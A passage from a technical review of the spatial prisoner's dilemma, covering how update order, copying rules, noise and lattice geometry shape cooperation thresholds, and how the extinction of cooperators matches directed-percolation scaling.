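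The argument resumed in *Nature* in 1996, when Mukherji, Rajan and Slagle reported that cooperation in the high-temptation window also fails if only some players update out of step with the rest, or if players sometimes choose at random. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1996) replied in the same journal with *Robustness of cooperation*. According to Saif and Gade (2009), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, Nowak's side held over these years that synchronous and asynchronous updating give similar results at some temptations but different ones between 1.8 and 2, and that discrete time suits the many species that interact in one phase and reproduce in the next.

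Both sides were right about the temptations they had simulated. With eight neighbours and self-interaction, update order determines whether cooperators survive when b is between 1.8 and 2, but below 1.8 they survive under either order. Huberman and Glance were wrong to extend their result to every lattice containing a defector. However, the original model's best-known result, a constant cooperator share of about 32 per cent, does occur only with synchronous updating.

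### Why cooperators need to advance together

The payoffs at a straight front show why the window closes. When cooperators on the left face defectors on the right at b = 1.85, each front cooperator earns 6 and each front defector earns 5.55. With synchronous updating, all the front defectors become cooperators at the same time, so the front stays straight as it advances.

If players revise one at a time, a single defector on the front switches to cooperation first. The defectors directly above and below it now touch four cooperators and earn 4 × 1.85 = 7.4, while the cooperators they can copy earn at most 7, even with an extra cooperating neighbour. These two therefore keep defecting, and so do the next ones along the front, because they have a neighbouring defector who earns 7.4. The player who switched earns only 4, so at its next turn it copies one of the defectors earning 7.4, and the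 front does not move. The same happens at any b above 7/4, where 4b exceeds 7.

Defectors at the corners of a large block do not have this problem, and they still gain ground once b is above 9/5. The same happens wherever an uneven front leaves a defector touching five cooperators. When b is between 9/5 and 2, asynchronous updating therefore stops the cooperators' straight fronts but leaves the defectors' corners free to grow. Between 7/4 and 9/5, both the fronts and the corners stall, so cooperators can hold their ground. Szabó and Tőke briefly give the same reason, that randomness prevents cooperators from advancing along straight lines.

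Cooperation can survive without full synchrony, but only if nearly all players revise in each time step. Saif and Gade gave each player a probability p of revising per step, with b = 1.83, eight neighbours and self-interaction. Extrapolating to a very large lattice, they estimated that cooperators die out below p = 0.868 and survive above it. The density of cooperators jumps at this threshold instead of rising gradually from zero. On a 60 × 60 lattice, cooperators and defectors needed a p of about 0.905 to coexist lastingly, and at slightly lower values they coexisted for a long time before cooperation collapsed. At the large-lattice threshold, about 13 per cent of players sit out each step, close to the 15 per cent or so that Mukherji and colleagues had found sufficient to eliminate cooperation.

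Other work describes a similarly abrupt effect but a different type of transition. *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014) reports that Grilo and Correia also varied the degree of synchrony and found that small changes could drastically alter the level of cooperation, in a way that resembles a continuous transition. The survey adds that researchers often update asynchronously without mentioning it, which makes it hard to tell which published curves are comparable.

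### Other small changes to the model

Cooperation at high temptation depends on several details besides update order. In *Robustness and fragility*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) started from the original model at b = 1.85 on an 81 × 81 lattice, where about 32 per cent of players cooperate, and changed one assumption at a time.

| Change at b = 1.85 | Share of cooperators in the long run |
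|---|---|
| None | about 32% |
| Players choose at random 4% of the time | about 15% |
| Players choose at random 5% of the time | about 3% |
| No self-interaction | none, apart from a few small clusters |
| Players revise one after another | none |
| P raised from 0 to 0.1 | none, apart from a few small clusters |

When players choose at random 5 per cent of the time, those choices alone would produce 2.5 per cent cooperators, so almost nothing is left of the original effect. The small clusters in the table survive only in runs that start with many cooperators, and they disappear once players make occasional random choices.

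The straight front explains two more of these results. Without self-interaction, a front cooperator earns 5, less than the defector's 5.55. With self-interaction and P = 0.1, the front defector also collects 0.1 from each of its five defecting neighbours and from itself, so it earns 6.15, more than the cooperator's 6. For general P, the front advances only if b is below 2 − 2P, so a punishment payoff of 0.1 is enough to close the window. The weak scaling, which sets P = S, therefore affects the result here.

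Cooperation in the same model is much more robust at b = 1.3. Izquierdo and colleagues applied all four changes at once, with 5 per cent random choices, and started with only 25 per cent cooperators. More than half the players cooperated in the long run.

### Update order matters less than the copying rule

In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) compared the two update orders across a grid of S and T values, using several copying rules and no self-interaction. With eight neighbours, update order made almost no difference when players copied a better-earning neighbour with a probability proportional to the payoff difference. The time course was also the same if each generation contained the same number of revisions. Under unconditional imitation, the main differences appeared in snowdrift games with T above 5/3 and S below about 0.3.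 They describe the influence of asynchrony as the exception rather than the rule.

Their survey is a good guide to the whole payoff plane, but its grid steps of 0.05 are coarse for the weak prisoner's dilemma. Without self-interaction, both strategies can advance only when T is between 8/5 and 5/3, and the grid has only one value strictly inside that interval, T = 1.65.

The choice of copying rule had a far larger effect than update order. Among the rules Roca and colleagues tested, only unconditional imitation produced substantial cooperation across the prisoner's dilemma. Under the others, the lattice gave almost no benefit except at temptations close to 1. They attribute the difference to the flat boundaries between clusters, which advance uniformly under unconditional imitation, a deterministic rule, but irregularly under the random rules.

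An earlier survey, Hauert's *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (2002), also found surprisingly little difference between synchronous and asynchronous updating. Randomness in the copying rule had a much larger effect. Asynchronous updating softened the abrupt changes in cooperator density and tended to lower that density. Hauert also noted that static islands of cooperators are fragile. A 3 × 3 block can last indefinitely under unconditional imitation with either update order, but a small random element in the copying rule destroys it.

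Roca and colleagues object that Hauert's runs were far too short, at 48 generations on a 51 × 51 lattice where they estimate that convergence takes well over 1,000. Hauert chose short runs to keep the edges of the lattice from affecting the result, and acknowledged that they tend to overstate how common the rarer strategy is. Hauert also varied the payoffs in steps of 0.2, which skips the values between 8/5 and 5/3, where synchronous updating matters most, and those between 1 and 1.2, where cooperators survive under many noisy rules. Hauert's general conclusion about randomness has held up, but these simulations cannot settle the dispute over Huberman and Glance's result.

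### Noise turns the steps into slopes

Noisy pairwise imitation removes the sharp steps of the deterministic curve. A defector with m cooperating neighbours earns mb − n more than a cooperator earning n. The probability that the cooperator copies the defector varies smoothly with this margin, which is zero at the break point b = n/m. As the margin rises from −2K to 2K, the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88, so the step at each break point spreads over an interval of b that is 4K/m wide.

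At the break point 3/2, a defector with two cooperating neighbours ties with a cooperator earning 3. Most of the change in this contest takes place over the following ranges:

| Noise K | Range of b |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.48 to 1.52 |
| 0.1 | 1.40 to 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 to 2.00 |

In Szabó and Tőke's simulations with four neighbours and self-interaction, the density still falls in visible steps at K = 0.1, including steps at 4/3 and 3/2, but the curve is smooth at K = 0.5. With eight neighbours the break points are closer together, so less noise merges them. For example, 8/7 and 7/6 are only 0.024 apart. Noise spreads the step at 8/7 over an interval about 0.011 wide at K = 0.02 and about 0.057 wide at K = 0.1. At K = 0.02, Szabó and Tőke could still see steps at 8/7, 7/6, 6/5 and 5/4. At any K above zero, even a steep step is a continuous slope.

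Noise also creates a range of temptations above 1 in which everyone ends up cooperating. With four neighbours, self-interaction and K = 0.5, defectors die out when b is below 1.2687 and cooperators die out when b is above 1.6644. Defectors die out at low temptation because they move around the lattice at random. When b is below 4/3, a lone defector converts one neighbour, but the pair cannot spread, and one of the two, chosen at random, soon switches back. The remaining defector is then either at the original site or one site away.

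Under noisy imitation, small gangs of defectors drift across the lattice, merge when they meet and occasionally split or vanish. In the deterministic model, the gangs stay in positions set by the starting pattern. The starting mix therefore has a lasting influence on the density under unconditional imitation but not under noisy imitation.

With eight neighbours the noisy rule ends cooperation much earlier than either form of the deterministic one:

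| Copying rule, with eight neighbours and self-interaction | Highest temptation at which cooperators last |
|---|---|
| Unconditional imitation, synchronous | 2 |
| Unconditional imitation, asynchronous | about 1.8 |
| Noisy pairwise imitation, asynchronous, K = 0.02, 0.1 or 0.5 | below 1.4 |

(The table leaves out isolated static blocks, which can survive beyond 2 under unconditional imitation.)

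Much of the gap between 1.8 and 1.4 comes from how many neighbours a player compares itself with at once. Under unconditional imitation, a cooperator beside a corner defector also compares itself with the cooperators behind it, who earn 9, so it keeps cooperating until 5b exceeds 9, or b exceeds 1.8. Under pairwise imitation it compares itself with one neighbour at a time, so the higher payoffs of those cooperators no longer protect it. A cooperator beside the corner earns 7, so the corner defector out-earns it once b exceeds 7/5. This comparison does not determine the threshold, because cooperators also win comparisons elsewhere along the boundary.

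### The threshold against noise

A cooperation curve shows how the share of cooperators changes with b at a fixed K. Szabó and colleagues varied b at many noise levels K, on lattices of 400 × 400 to 2,000 × 2,000 sites with four neighbours per site and no self-interaction. They plotted the threshold b_c, above which cooperators die out, against K.

The threshold is highest at a noise of about K = 0.32 and falls to 1 both as the noise goes to zero and as it grows without limit. At a fixed temptation slightly above 1, cooperators therefore die out at very low noise, coexist with defectors at intermediate noise and die out at high noise. For b = 1.03, Szabó and Fáth report the two transitions at about K = 0.084 and K = 1.15. The density of cooperators goes to zero continuously at both.

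Two payoff comparisons explain most of this shape. At b = 1.03, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns about as much as a defector with three and clearly more than a defector with two.

| Noise K | Cooperator earning 3 copies defector earning 3.09 | Defector earning 2.06 copies cooperator earning 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 1.00 |
| 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 1.15 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
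| 10 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

At very low noise, defectors always win the near-tie, however small their advantage. At K = 0.32, each side wins the near-tie about half the time, but cooperators still win the clear contest 19 times out of 20. At higher noise, cooperators lose their advantage in the clear contest as well. Cooperation does best when K is large compared with the gain from defecting but small compared with the value of one extra cooperating neighbour.

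As the noise K goes to zero, pairwise imitation eliminates cooperators at any temptation above 1, while unconditional imitation leaves large domains of them intact up to 1.33. Pair approximation, a standard analytical method described in a later section, wrongly puts the extinction threshold at 2 in the same limit.

The diagram also shows that a single cooperation curve gives the threshold for only one value of K. Accurate studies at K = 0.1 and K = 0.4 will find different thresholds on the same lattice, because the threshold depends on K as well as on the game.

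### Overlapping triangles

The threshold's fall to 1 at zero noise depends on the lattice. The Kagome lattice consists of triangles that meet at their corners. Each site belongs to two triangles and has four neighbours, the same number as on the square lattice. On the Kagome lattice, the threshold is 3/2 at zero noise and falls steadily as K increases, so noise never helps cooperators.

A single triangle of cooperators surrounded by defectors shows where the 3/2 comes from. Each cooperator earns 2. One of them, A, also belongs to a second triangle with two defectors, X and Y. X and Y each touch one cooperator and earn b, so one of them, say X, will copy A. A now has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while Y touches both A and X and earns 2b. If b is below 3/2, A earns more than Y, so Y cannot convert A and will copy A when the two are matched. X earns 1 and may defect again before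 then, but A can convert it again. Once the second triangle is all cooperators, its corners can spread cooperation to the triangles beyond in the same way.

The same sequence fails on the square lattice. In a 2 × 2 block of cooperators, each earns 2. Let A and B be neighbours on one side of the block, with defectors X beyond A and Y beyond B. If X copies A, then A earns 3. Y now borders two cooperators, B and X, and earns 2b, while B still earns 2. Y therefore earns more than B at any temptation b above 1, and at zero noise B defects whenever the simulation matches it with Y. A's higher payoff doesn't help, because A and Y are not neighbours. On the Kagome lattice, by contrast, the new cooperator raises the payoff of the player next to the next defector.

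Triangles help cooperation only if they connect across the lattice. Szabó and colleagues also tested a lattice of four-site cliques, in which each player is linked to the other three members of its clique and to one player in another clique. The chance that two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other is 1/2 on this lattice, compared with 1/3 on the Kagome lattice and 0 on the square one. Yet the threshold was almost the same as on the square lattice and fell to 1 at zero noise, because the overlapping triangles do not extend beyond each clique.

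| Lattice | Neighbours | Do overlapping triangles span the lattice? | Threshold as noise goes to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | No triangles | 1 |
| Four-site cliques | 4 | No, only within cliques | 1 |
| Honeycomb | 3 | No triangles | 1 |
| Cubic | 6 | No triangles | 1 |
| Kagome | 4 | Yes | 3/2 |
| Triangular | 6 | Yes | above 1 |
| Square with diagonals | 8 | Yes | above 1 |

The study includes full diagrams only for the square, clique and Kagome lattices. Its results for the other lattices come from preliminary simulations, and the general rule is a conjecture. The rule is known to fail for a one-dimensional chain in which each player also interacts with its second neighbours. Overlapping triangles span this chain, but the population switches sharply from all cooperators to all defectors as b rises, with no coexistence.

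Roca and colleagues compared regular lattices with random networks that had the same number of neighbours. They found that the spatial arrangement made a clear difference with six or eight neighbours but little with four, and they attribute this to the share of triangles. The clique lattice shows that this share is not enough by itself, at least under noisy pairwise imitation at low K.

### How people on grids revise their choices

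Laboratory experiments give little support to either copying rule as a description of people. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed the decisions of 400 people who played the prisoner's dilemma on square lattices, in 15 groups with fixed neighbours and 10 groups whose neighbours changed after every round. They found that people revised their strategies in consistent ways in both settings, and concluded that these revisions do not promote cooperation in social networks. Experiments of this kind have found substantially less cooperation than the lattice models predict. Groups of about 16 people are far too small to show a threshold, so the experiments do not test the curve itself. They do make unconditional imitation hard to defend as a model of human choice, and they leave modellers to choose the value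 of K, which on a four-neighbour lattice determines whether any cooperators survive at a temptation of 1.03.

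## Large simulations near the threshold: a steep but continuous fall

Noise turns the steps of the deterministic curve into slopes, but the transition at the end of a slope can still be either continuous or discontinuous. Telling the two apart requires measuring how the density of cooperators depends on the distance to the threshold, very close to the threshold, where few cooperators remain. Several groups have done this for noisy pairwise imitation, and they all found that the density falls continuously and more steeply as b approaches b_c.

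### Measuring the end of the curve

The usual test plots the logarithm of the density ρ against the logarithm of the distance to the threshold, b_c − b. If the density follows the power law ρ ∝ (b_c − b)^β, the points lie on a straight line with slope β. If the density jumped, the points would level off at the value from which the drop starts.

Nobody knows the threshold beforehand, so researchers have to fit b_c and β together. They try different values of b_c and keep the one that gives the straightest line. A wrong value bends the line at its lower end. If the assumed threshold is 0.001 too high, a point that is really 0.001 away appears at 0.002, while a point 0.05 away hardly moves. The result therefore depends on the points nearest the threshold, which are the hardest to measure.

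Szabó and Tőke made the first of these measurements in 1998, using four neighbours and self-interaction on lattices of 200 to 1,000 sites a side. They needed the large lattices near the ends of the curve. Hauert and Szabó repeated the test in the cost scaling without self-interaction, and Szabó and Fáth did so in the weak scaling. Two more recent studies also used the weak scaling. Amaral and de Oliveira (2021), in *Criticality and Griffiths phases in random games with quenched disorder*, located the threshold at noise K = 0.1. Santos, Ferreira and Figueiredo (2017), in *Phase diagram and criticality of the two-dimensional prisoner's dilemma model*, covered a wide range of noise levels with and without self-interaction.

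| Study | Self-interaction | Noise K | Side of lattice | Threshold | Exponent β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szabó and Tőke | yes | 0.1 | 200–1,000 | b = 1.8472 | 0.56 ± 0.03 |
| Szabó and Tőke | yes | 0.5 | 200–1,000 | b = 1.6644 | 0.59 ± 0.03 |
| Santos and colleagues | yes | 1 | 100–200 | b = 1.6305 | 0.557 ± 0.006 |
| Hauert and Szabó | no | 0.1 | 400–1,000 | r = 0.02112 | 0.57 ± 0.03 |
| Amaral and de Oliveira | no | 0.1 | 100–1,000 | b = 1.0356 | (measured decay over time instead) |
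| Szabó and Fáth | no | 0.4 | not given | b = 1.07277 | data follow a line of slope 0.58 |
| Santos and colleagues | no | 1 | 100–200 | b = 1.0354 | 0.587 ± 0.008 |

All of these simulations use four neighbours and random update order. The thresholds range from barely above 1 to 1.85, mostly because of self-interaction, but the exponents all lie between 0.55 and 0.60.

Without self-interaction, the thresholds at K = 0.1 and K = 1 are almost the same, although the noise is ten times higher at K = 1. These noise levels lie on either side of the one at which Szabó and colleagues found that the threshold peaks.

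The smallest error bars in the table are probably too small. Santos and colleagues used lattices of at most 200 sites a side and found an exponent of 0.557 ± 0.006, about four error bars below the 0.583 expected from theory. They read the exponent off the best straight line for a chosen threshold, so the quoted error probably reflects the scatter of the points around that line and leaves out the uncertainty in the threshold. The exponents with errors of 0.03 are less precise, but their errors are more realistic.

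### Colonies that wander, split and vanish

Pictures of the lattice show the two strategies thoroughly mixed in the middle of the curve, where about half the players cooperate (at b = 1.4 with self-interaction and K = 0.1). Close to the threshold, only scattered colonies of cooperators remain. Szabó and Tőke observed that these colonies constantly change position, size and shape. A colony can split, and two colonies can merge, which improves their chances of survival. An isolated colony can also vanish.

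A colony of cooperators both gains and loses ground because of the payoffs at its edge. In the game without self-interaction at K = 0.1 and b = 1.0356, each cooperator on a straight edge has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the defector facing it earns 1.04. Cooperators win nearly every such contest, so new cooperators keep appearing in front of the edge. Each new cooperator has only one cooperating neighbour and earns 1. The defectors beside it now touch two cooperators and earn 2.07, so they can easily convert it back unless the edge cooperators next to them convert them first.

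The colony is in danger when two new cooperators appear with a single defector between them. That defector touches three cooperators and earns 3.11. The edge cooperator behind it earns 3 and, if it compares itself with the defector, copies it with probability 0.74. The new defector also touches three cooperators, so the same comparison repeats one row deeper inside the colony.

*Spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with three strategies and external constraints* (Szabó, Antal and colleagues, 2000) described this sequence for players who copy only better-earning neighbours. The squeezed defector then wins at every b above 1, and defectors take over the colony layer by layer until no cooperators are left. With some noise, cooperators win part of these contests, and the colony's edge moves irregularly in both directions. Cooperators win fewer contests as b rises. The threshold is the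 value of b at which colonies no longer split often enough to replace those that vanish.

### The link to epidemics

The contact process, which the mathematician Theodore Harris proposed in 1974 as a simple model of an epidemic, behaves in much the same way. Each site of a lattice is either healthy or infected. Infected sites recover at one constant rate and infect their neighbours at another. Whether the infection lasts depends on the ratio of the two rates, and once the last infected site has recovered, the infection cannot return. Likewise, when players only imitate one another, cooperation cannot return once the last cooperator is gone.

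In one special case, the two models are identical. Szabó, Antal and colleagues put players on a line and forced each revising player to cooperate with probability p. Otherwise, the player compared itself with a random neighbour and copied it if the neighbour earned more. On a line, a defector always earns more than a cooperator next to it, so defection spreads by contact and disappears at random, exactly as an infection does in the contact process. Defectors die out when p exceeds 0.2327, a value that follows directly from the known threshold of the one-dimensional contact process. (The roles are reversed here, with defection as the infection.)

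On a square lattice, the game and the contact process differ in detail but become alike on large scales close to the threshold. Physicists group such models by their exponents into universality classes. The contact process belongs to the directed percolation class, named after a model of fluid seeping through porous material in which the fluid can only move downwards. In the game, time takes the place of the downward direction, because cooperation can spread sideways from site to site but only forwards in time. In two space dimensions, the density exponent of this class is 0.583.

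In the early 1980s, Hans-Karl Janssen and Peter Grassberger conjectured that a model belongs to this class if a single quantity measures its activity, it has one absorbing state, its interactions are short-ranged, and it has no special symmetry or conservation law. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't fit perfectly because it has two absorbing states, all cooperators and all defectors. Szabó and Tőke called this a curiosity of the model. Villegas and Meloni explain that the second absorbing state doesn't matter at this end of the curve because a population of cooperators is unstable when T is above 1. A few defectors can multiply in it, so only the all-defector state attracts the population. The payoffs also differ between the two strategies, which rules out the class of models where the two uniform states are equivalent.

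Villegas and Meloni also derive an equation for the density of cooperators in a small patch of the population. For two-player games, close to extinction, its main terms are

∂ρ/∂t = gρ − hρ² + D∇²ρ + σ√ρ η,

where ρ is the local density and g, h, D and σ are constants. The term gρ gives the net growth of cooperators when they are rare, and hρ² gives the losses from crowding. The term with D describes cooperation spreading into neighbouring patches. The last term is random, with η standing for noise that is independent from place to place and moment to moment. Its size is proportional to √ρ, so it disappears when there are no cooperators, and an empty patch stays empty until cooperation arrives from outside. A different payoff, noise level or lattice changes the constants but leaves the form of the equation alone. The exponents depend only on this form and on the number of dimensions, which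 is why such different thresholds come with the same exponent.

If we ignore space and chance, the density settles where gρ = hρ², so ρ = g/h. The growth rate of rare cooperators, g, passes through zero at the threshold, so the density falls in a straight line and β is 1. Hauert and Szabó found this kind of fall in simulations on random networks, where each player still has four neighbours but those neighbours can be anywhere in the population. Cooperators also survived at higher costs there than on the square lattice.

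On the square lattice, new colonies form next to the colonies they split from, so they collide more often than they would in a mixed population. Other regions lose their last colony and stay without cooperators for a long time. These local extinctions have the greatest effect when colonies are rare, so near the threshold the density falls more steeply than the straight line.

### Why the fall looks sudden

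With β = 0.583, the slope of the curve is proportional to (b_c − b)^−0.417, which grows without limit as b approaches b_c. The density loses little at first and most of it at the end:

| Remaining distance to the threshold | Remaining density |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Half of the density disappears in the last 30 per cent of the distance. The density falls to a tenth of its starting value only in the last 2 per cent. If 20 per cent of players cooperate when b is 0.01 below the threshold, for instance, a simulation has to come within 0.0002 of it to find 2 per cent. (These figures assume that the power law already holds at the starting point, which is only true fairly close to the threshold.)

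Cooperation also falls over such a narrow range of temptations that a coarse scan can miss the decline. Without self-interaction, a scan at b = 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 finds cooperators only at the first point when K = 0.1 or K = 1, where the threshold is a little above 1.035. The whole decline inside the prisoner's dilemma then lies between the first two points. At K = 0.4, where the threshold is 1.073, the scan also finds cooperators at b = 1.05. In the cost scaling at K = 0.1, the threshold is r = 0.0211, so a scan from r = 0 in steps of 0.05 passes it in the first step.

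With self-interaction at K = 0.5, by contrast, cooperators and defectors coexist over a range of about 0.4 in b, and the same step size gives eight points within it. The curve then appears to decline gradually but end abruptly. The last two points before the threshold of 1.6644 are at b = 1.60 and 1.65. By the power law, the density of cooperators at 1.65 is about 42 per cent of the density at 1.60, and at 1.70 it is zero. Joining these points makes cooperation appear to collapse suddenly, even though the simulated model has no jump.

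### Fluctuations, distances and times

Three other quantities grow without limit as the density shrinks. Szabó and Fáth give their exponents for two-dimensional directed percolation:

| Quantity | Varies as | Change when the distance to the threshold shrinks tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator density | distance^0.583 | falls by a factor of 3.8 |
| Fluctuations of the density | distance^−0.35 | grow by a factor of 2.2 |
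| Correlation length | distance^−0.733 | grows by a factor of 5.4 |
| Relaxation time | distance^−1.295 | grows by a factor of 20 |

Fluctuations here are the variance of the density of cooperators over time, multiplied by the number of sites so that lattices of different sizes can be compared. If players changed strategy independently, the variance would shrink as cooperators became rare. Near the threshold, however, cooperators appear and disappear in colonies, so the density varies much more than independent changes would make it.

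The correlation length is the distance over which the strategies of two sites are statistically related. All cooperators within a region descend, by copying, from a few earlier colonies. As the threshold approaches, fewer colonies survive and their descendants move further, so the regions with and without cooperators grow larger. The relaxation time is how long the effects of a disturbance or of the starting pattern last. Close to the threshold, colonies are almost as likely to grow as to shrink, so a surplus or shortage of cooperators lasts a long time.

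Because of these two growth rates, accurate measurements near the threshold need a lattice much wider than the correlation length and a run much longer than the relaxation time. To come ten times closer to the threshold with the same quality of data, a simulation needs about 29 times as many sites and 20 times as many steps, or nearly 600 times as much computing. Over the same range, the measured density falls by a factor of less than four. Because of these demands, Hauert and Szabó had to lengthen their averaging period a hundredfold as they approached the threshold. Lattices that are too small and runs that are too short give misleading results, which the section on small lattices and short runs examines.

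### Tests that follow cooperation over time

The slow dynamics near the threshold also provide a second way to find it, without waiting for the density to settle. A decay test starts with many cooperators and tracks their density over time. Below the threshold the density levels off, above it the density falls exponentially, and exactly at the threshold it falls as a power of time, t^−0.451 for directed percolation. At that rate, a run a hundred times longer lowers the density only by a factor of eight. On logarithmic axes, the curve for the threshold is straight while the others bend up or down, so a small error in b_c is easy to see in a long run.

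A spreading test runs the simulation many times, each time starting with a few cooperators on a lattice otherwise full of defectors. At the threshold of directed percolation, the share of runs with surviving cooperators also falls as t^−0.451. The average number of cooperators, counting the runs in which they died out, grows as t^0.230, and the mean squared radius of the surviving clusters grows as t^1.133. If the lattice is large enough that cooperators never reach its edge, its size does not affect the result.

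Amaral and de Oliveira used both tests at K = 0.1, starting the decay runs with 99 per cent cooperators and the spreading runs with a single 3 × 3 block of cooperators. Santos and colleagues started their decay runs with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. Villegas and Meloni ran the largest simulations, using two-player games on triangular lattices of up to 4,096 sites a side and about 460 million spreading runs, each starting from a single cooperator. They fixed T at 1.1, varied S, and found that cooperators survive when S is above 0.03754. A positive S makes the game a snowdrift game, so they were testing the same imitation process slightly outside the prisoner's dilemma.

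Saif and Gade (2009), in *Dynamic Phase Transition in Prisoner's Dilemma on a Lattice with Stochastic Modifications*, a separate paper from their study of partial synchrony, used Nowak and May's original rules with b fixed at 1.05, but made each cooperator switch to defection with probability p after each step. Cooperators die out at p = 0.2708, and the density exponent is 0.57 ± 0.01. All-defect is the model's only absorbing state, so the model meets the conditions of the Janssen–Grassberger conjecture.

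| Study | Decay of density | Growth in number from a seed | Growth in squared radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed percolation | 0.451 | 0.230 | 1.133 |
| Amaral and de Oliveira | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 0.243 ± 0.006 | |
| Santos and colleagues, K = 1, no self-interaction | 0.455 ± 0.004 | | |
| Santos and colleagues, K = 1, self-interaction | 0.435 ± 0.002 | | |
| Saif and Gade | 0.456 ± 0.001 | 0.232 ± 0.004 | 1.114 ± 0.003 |
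| Villegas and Meloni | 0.45 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.02 | 1.135 ± 0.002 |

All the values are close to those of directed percolation. Some differ by many times the stated error, such as 0.435 ± 0.002 against 0.451, but such estimates shift if the assumed threshold is slightly off. Villegas and Meloni account for this in their error bars, and all their results agree with the directed percolation class. Together, these tests are stronger evidence than the density exponent alone, because they measure how fast cooperation spreads and dies as well as how much of it remains.

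Saif and Gade studied a different route to extinction, in which the temptation stays fixed and cooperators disappear as spontaneous defection becomes more common. Their results show that the continuous fall doesn't require noisy pairwise imitation. They also tested whether the result depends on setting S to zero. With S = −0.5, cooperators die out at p = 0.132, about half the earlier value, but the decay exponent is still 0.432. Setting S to zero therefore affects where the threshold lies much more than how the density approaches it.

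Gelimson, Cremer and Frey (2013) provide a less straightforward confirmation in *Mobility, fitness collection, and the breakdown of cooperation*. In their model, individuals collect payoffs throughout their lives, and a neighbour of the other type replaces them at a rate proportional to its average payoff plus a constant. With a benefit of 1 and no movement, cooperators die out when the cost exceeds 0.163. They recorded the lifetime and extent of every cluster that eventually disappeared. Near the critical cost, both grew as directed percolation predicts, with exponents of 1.23 to 1.26 for lifetime, with errors of 0.05 to 0.08 (expected 1.295), and 0.733 to 0.739 for extent (expected 0.734).

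However, Gelimson, Cremer and Frey found no range of costs in which both strategies persist. Cooperators take over the whole lattice below the critical cost, and defectors do above it. They conclude that directed percolation doesn't require a coexistence phase. Alternatively, a coexistence range may exist but be too narrow to detect on lattices of 100 to 300 sites a side. Santos and colleagues found that the range can become extremely narrow when payoffs have little influence on copying. Without self-interaction, its width falls from 0.059 at K = 1 to 0.0038 at K = 10, where it runs from 0.9977 to 1.0015. The model of Gelimson, Cremer and Frey supports the growth of lengths and times near the threshold, but it can't show a density falling gradually to zero.

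At high noise, Santos and colleagues had trouble measuring the density exponent. Above K = 2 without self-interaction, and above K = 10 with it, the density seemed to stop at a large positive value at the threshold, and a straight-line fit was no longer possible. This apparent jump is more likely to come from the small lattice than from a discontinuous transition. The decay over time still gave exponents of about 0.44 at K = 10 and K = 100, close to the directed percolation value. Santos and colleagues also averaged only over runs in which both strategies survived, on lattices of 200 sites a side, and such averages cannot go to zero.

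### Where defectors die out

Under noisy imitation, the same argument applies with the roles reversed near the upper end of the cooperation curve, because wandering groups of defectors split, merge and vanish there much as colonies of cooperators do at the other end. The share of defectors should therefore grow from zero as (b − b_c1)^0.583, where b_c1 is the lower threshold, below which everyone cooperates.

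Szabó and Tőke found an exponent of 0.62 ± 0.05 at K = 0.5. They found no clear power law at K = 0.1, which they attribute to copying probabilities that change sharply with b when the noise is low. The rates at which gangs move, split and disappear then vary so much that the power law holds only extremely close to the threshold, if it is visible at all. Santos and colleagues found an exponent of 0.568 at K = 1, both with self-interaction (threshold 1.3110) and without it (threshold 0.9765).

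Without self-interaction, the lower threshold is below 1, outside the prisoner's dilemma. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4b, while each cooperator next to it has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. At zero noise, the defector can therefore spread whenever b is above 3/4. With self-interaction, these cooperators earn 4 and the limit rises to 1. Noise raises both limits because wandering gangs of defectors can disappear. At K = 0.4 without self-interaction, Szabó and Fáth put the lower threshold at 0.9520, so some defectors are already present at b = 1, where the prisoner's dilemma begins.

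The width of the range between the two thresholds determines how steep the curve looks overall. Without self-interaction, this range shrinks towards zero as the noise increases. Santos and colleagues report that it stays open with self-interaction, contrary to a sketch in Szabó and Fáth that shows it closing. In their data, the range is 0.32 wide at K = 1 and 0.08 wide at K = 100. It is still open at the highest noise they simulated, but the simulations don't show how narrow it becomes at higher noise.

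### When players differ permanently

The arguments for directed percolation assume that all players have the same payoffs. Amaral and de Oliveira tested what happens when payoffs differ between players. At the start of each run, they gave every player its own fixed payoff table by shifting each of the four payoffs by a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3. On average the shifts favour neither strategy, but the threshold at K = 0.1 rose from 1.0356 to between 1.18 and 1.19.

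Fixed differences between players also changed the end of the curve. The density of cooperators fell as a power of time over a range of temptations, with an exponent that changed with b, whereas with identical players it decays exponentially as soon as b exceeds the threshold. Physicists call such a range a Griffiths phase. It arises because some patches of the lattice happen to contain players whose payoffs favour cooperation. Large patches of this kind are rare, but cooperation lasts extremely long in them, so the average density falls slowly. Cooperators will still die out eventually on a finite lattice.

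The slow decay occurs only when the differences between players are permanent. Preliminary simulations in which the payoffs changed over time showed no trace of it. In a model with lasting differences, a curve measured after 10,000 steps can therefore show a long tail of cooperators at temptations where none would survive in the end. The share of defectors also fell slowly at the other end of the curve, at temptations below about 0.87.

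## Mathematical approximations and exact results

The mathematical methods in this section derive the cooperation curve from the copying rule instead of measuring it in simulations. To do so, some replace the lattice with a cruder description, and others keep the lattice but either change how players copy or assume that payoffs have almost no effect on copying.

### The well-mixed population

The crudest description drops the lattice altogether. Suppose each player meets z partners drawn at random from a large population in which a fraction ρ cooperate. In the weak scaling a cooperator then earns U_C = zρ and a defector earns U_D = zρb. Under noisy pairwise imitation, the density rises when a defector copies a cooperator and falls when a cooperator copies a defector. The two kinds of meeting are equally frequent, each with probability ρ(1 − ρ), so only the copying probabilities differ. Subtracting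 one from the other gives the equation that Szabó and colleagues use as their starting point:

dρ/dt = −ρ(1 − ρ) tanh[(U_D − U_C)/2K].

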